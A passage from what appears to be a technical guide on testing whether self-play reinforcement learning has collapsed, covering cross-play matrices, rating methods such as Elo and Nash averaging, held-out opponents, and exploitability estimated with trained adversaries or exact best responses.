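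Familiarity with the game could also help, since the models' training data may have included text about *OvercookedV2*. However, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens. In two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves, its programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for PPO self-play.

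## Testing whether collapse has been prevented

A policy can win most of its training games and still have collapsed, because its opponents' play may have narrowed along with its own. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resources required. Each failure looks different in the results and needs a different remedy.

| Failure | How it appears | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The win rate dips against checkpoints of a certain age | Return those checkpoints to the pool and draw them more often |
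| Cycling | Wins and losses form rings in the cross-play matrix | Strengthen the pull towards the reference policy, or reduce it more slowly |
| Entropy collapse | The policy is nearly certain at decisions that call for mixing | Raise the entropy bonus |
| Overfitting to the pool | Results are much better against stored opponents than held-out ones | Add exploiters or opponents from other training runs |

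### Training logs

Average action entropy is a poor way to detect collapse on its own. If 2% of decisions require a 50/50 mix of two actions and the policy becomes deterministic at all of them, the average falls by only 0.014 nats. It is better to log the action probabilities separately at decisions where mixing matters, such as holding a weak card in the bluffing game. In larger games, good candidates are decisions where two actions with different effects have almost the same expected payoff, because at equilibrium a player mixes only between equally good actions.

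The log should cover what the program plays after any search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a common form of tree search settles on a single action as it runs more simulations, which makes it easier for a worst-case opponent to exploit.

The other useful log is the learner's win rate against checkpoints of every age. A low win rate counts as forgetting only if an earlier version did better. If checkpoint 30 beat checkpoint 10 in 70% of games and checkpoint 40 beats checkpoint 10 in only 45%, the learner has forgotten some of what it knew about beating checkpoint 10. With 40 old checkpoints and a 95% margin of error, about one win rate will seem to drop by chance, so it makes sense to replay any matchup that shows a drop before changing the pool.

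### The cross-play matrix

Playing all the checkpoints against each other reveals cycles that may not appear in the latest policy's record. For example, if the program saves a checkpoint after every switch in the bluffing game's best-response cycle, each checkpoint beats the one before it by 1/4 or 1/2 of a chip per hand. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see every one as an improvement. But each checkpoint also loses by the same amounts to the one three saves back, and ties with the one four saves back, which is identical. In a payoff matrix sorted by age, these results form stripes of wins and losses parallel to the diagonal.

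The matrix should also include policies from several training runs. McDonald and colleagues played 2,400 games for each pair of methods in FootsiesGym, with each of five policies from one method facing each of five from the other. More games would have measured those policies more precisely, but predicting how another training run would turn out would require more runs.

### What a single rating hides

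Elo sets each player's rating so that the predicted total of wins matches the actual total. Many different tables of results have the same totals and therefore give the same ratings. For example, rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, even though paper always wins.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives an example of a cycle from Go. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat a rival program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. Giving each program two extra numbers to represent cycles was enough to predict all three favourites.

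Elo can mislead even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), one agent usually beats both of the others, yet it gets the same rating as an agent that usually beats only one.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* introduced Nash averaging, which instead rates each policy by its average result against the maximum-entropy equilibrium mixture of all the policies. Adding copies of a policy doesn't change these ratings, but it can reverse a ranking based on plain averages, as it did in the bluffing game.

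But the ratings can jump when the results barely change. In another example from the same paper, a policy's rating falls from 0 to −1.5, in log-odds, when a small change in the results removes one opponent from the mixture. Sampling error could cause the same jump. Nash averaging also gives no weight to opponents outside the mixture, so if the learner's win rate against a weak old checkpoint drops from 95% to 55%, its rating may not change.

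It works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to more players and to games where interests partly coincide. The method finds a joint distribution over all players' strategies that minimizes the largest gain from switching to any one strategy. It fixes the ratings that this determines, then repeats the process for the remaining strategies. Adding copies of a strategy doesn't change these ratings either.

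Any of these ratings is useful for a quick ranking, but the developer should also keep the full match record. The record shows each policy's worst matchup, the number of opponents it beats, and any cycles, such as those that *Alpha-Kitten* found in 15% of trios among its top 20 agents.

### Held-out opponents

All the policies in a matrix may share a weakness if they trained against the same pool. To test for this, the developer needs opponents that were never in the pool and never used to choose settings or checkpoints. Policies from separate training runs are the easiest to obtain, and scripted players can add habits that self-play lacks. As training went on in FootsiesGym, for example, policies became less likely to attack an opponent that stood still.

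A lower win rate against held-out opponents doesn't prove overfitting, because those opponents may be stronger. One solution is to also test a second policy that never trained against either group. Suppose the learner wins 70% of games against stored opponents and 50% against held-out ones, while the second policy wins 60% and 58%. The held-out group is only slightly harder for the second policy, so most of the learner's 20-point gap probably comes from overfitting to the stored opponents. Dividing outside policies at random between the pool and the test set also makes the two groups more comparable.

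### Choosing a small test set

Testing every new checkpoint against hundreds of opponents is slow, and choosing a few by hand can leave out an important style. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, choose a small set whose weighted average result comes close to the score on the full test:

1. Play a varied group of policies against every candidate opponent.
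2. For each possible small set, choose weights for its members and calculate how far the resulting scores are from the full scores.
3. Draw N combinations of a policy and a way of weighting the full test, and average the k largest errors.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that average, repeat many times, and keep the set with the smallest error.

With k = 1 and N = 100, the method focuses on the policies that a small test would measure least accurately. With k = N, it minimises the average error, which is riskier if future policies resemble those policies.

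In the bluffing game, suppose the full test consists of the four policies with fixed habits. Testing against only "never bluff, always call" and "always bluff, never call", weighted equally, gives each of the four policies the same score as the full test. If the test instead uses only the two policies that never bluff, at least one policy's score is off by at least 1/4 of a chip, whatever the weights.

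An accurate average can still hide a bad matchup. Morrill and colleagues let the developer weight the full test in several ways, so one weighting could count only old checkpoints and another only outside opponents. The small set then has to reproduce those scores as well as the average. They recommend using varied policies, such as checkpoints from training, to choose the small set, because the accuracy guarantee covers only mixtures of the policies used to choose it. Developers who keep using the same small set to select checkpoints need a separate set for the final test.

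### Training a new adversary

An adversary trained from scratch can find weaknesses that no existing opponent exploits. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that freezing one player turns the game into a single-agent problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response. The developer trains adversaries for each seat, plays many games with each, then adds the best results from the two seats and halves the sum to estimate exploitability.

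Suppose a policy in the bluffing game calls two thirds of bets, as it should, but bluffs with every weak card. If every policy in its pool has become a copy of it, it wins half its hands against each of them and breaks even in chips. An adversary trained against it earns 1/3 of a chip as the bettor whatever the adversary does, so the adversary's overall result depends on how often it learns to call.

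| Adversary's calling rate | Policy's winnings as bettor | Adversary's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.083 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.117 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.167 |

The policy's true exploitability is 0.167, which an adversary reaches only by always calling. If training stops when the adversary calls 80% of bets, the estimate is 0.067. A learned adversary can never do better on average than the true best response, so its result is a lower bound on exploitability. A high estimate proves that the policy has a weakness, but a low one may mean only that the adversary trained badly.

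A negative gain, as in the first row, means that the search was inadequate, because the adversary did worse than a copy of the frozen policy would have done. Holeček and Lisý (2026) used this check in *NashDreamer* when they tested agents on 13-card Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. For each frozen policy, they trained ten PPO adversaries per seat for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the longest training run they tested, and evaluated each adversary over 100,000 games.

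In one study, measuring exploitability by the best adversary for each seat instead of the average made a large difference. Against the strongest Goofspiel agents, the best adversaries gained 0.168 in total over the two seats, while the average gain was 0.093. The least exploitable method was the same either way. Estimates made with different training budgets aren't comparable, because more training can raise them. When the evaluation uses few games, the best adversary may also have been lucky, so its result needs checking with new games.

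Testing with adversaries revealed a difference that did not appear in head-to-head matches. Holeček and Lisý's agents, which learned a model of the game and practised in it, did no better at Goofspiel against agents trained with DeepNash's method alone. But the adversaries gained 0.356 against the DeepNash-trained agents, about twice what they gained against Holeček and Lisý's, although individual training runs varied widely. EMAgnet's results in FootsiesGym showed a similar mismatch between the two kinds of test.

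Using several seeds is not enough if every adversary learns in the same way. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes running the test with three different learning methods, keeping the highest result, and checking that further training changes it by less than 1%, although an adversary can also stop improving because it is stuck.

### When the adversary finds nothing

Timbers and colleagues compared learned adversaries with exact best responses. Their neural-network adversaries recovered 86% to 97% of the possible gain in liar's dice and Leduc hold'em. In a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options, they recovered 99% against a random player but only 69% against a player who always calls.

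A more serious problem appeared in chess, where the adversary learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program that had been trained for 50,000 updates, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it never won against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest first training the adversary's network on games that the target plays against itself. Starting from a copy of the target might help for the same reason.

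In Go, the adversary beat even a strong program by leading it into nearly full boards, where the program passed and lost under the computer's scoring rules. The researchers' best guess is that the program had seen such boards only early in training and had forgotten how to judge them. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the program, so developers should inspect an exploit before training against it.

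An adversary that finds a real exploit is a useful addition to the pool. The next test then needs a new adversary, because the policy has trained against the old one.

This testing can take longer than training. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), training on sequential games took less than 4 hours per run, while estimating exploitability took up to 12. For poker, local best response needs less computation. It chooses each action as if both players would only check or call from then on. It found 99% of the possible gain against the player who always calls but only 65% against the random player, whereas the learned adversary did better against the random player. Since both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, a developer can run both and keep the higher result.

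### Exact exploitability

If the game is small enough, calculating an exact best response is better than training an adversary, and often much faster. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an adversary and 30 microseconds to calculate an exact best response.

Rudolph and colleagues extended exact calculation to games with millions of information states. They store the probabilities of each player's own action sequences instead of the whole game tree, which is about 1,000 times larger. Their software calculates the value of every sequence against the frozen opponent, then works backwards to choose the best action at each information state. This took 11 to 47 seconds in their five games, on a machine where the standard OpenSpiel library ran out of memory.

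For a larger game, the developer can shrink the deck or board, train the same kind of adversary on the smaller version, and compare its estimate with the exact value. This reveals a badly configured adversary, but one that does well in the small game may still miss weaknesses in the full one. Rudolph and colleagues warn that success in tiny games depends on precise play at a few familiar information states, while players in large games mostly face unfamiliar ones.

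### A collapse that a varied pool does not cure

Sometimes these tests reveal a weakness that no change of opponents can fix. For example, in the Kuhn poker experiment in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the first player trained normally for 10,000 hands, then lost the option to bet and had to fold to any bet. With PSRO and a population of five policies, that player averaged −0.42 chips per hand after the change, better than the −0.93 in ordinary self-play but far below the −0.04 before the change.

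The paper says that larger populations help, but its figures worsen from −0.28 with three policies to −0.42 with five and −0.60 with fifteen. This makes sense because the first player no longer has any choices, so the result depends only on how well the second player exploits that. The second player's best response is to bet every time, which wins 1 chip per hand. The losses with a population are smaller probably because the second player had not fully learned this response, not because the first player had become harder to exploit.

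An entropy bonus made no measurable difference either, since a player with one legal action has nothing to randomise. Removing only the opening bet, so that the first player could still call or fold, limited the loss to 0.07 chips per hand. Restoring all the actions brought the result back to about −0.03. A bug that wrongly marks actions as illegal could cause the same collapse, so when entropy suddenly drops to zero, the developer should check the list of legal actions before changing the pool.
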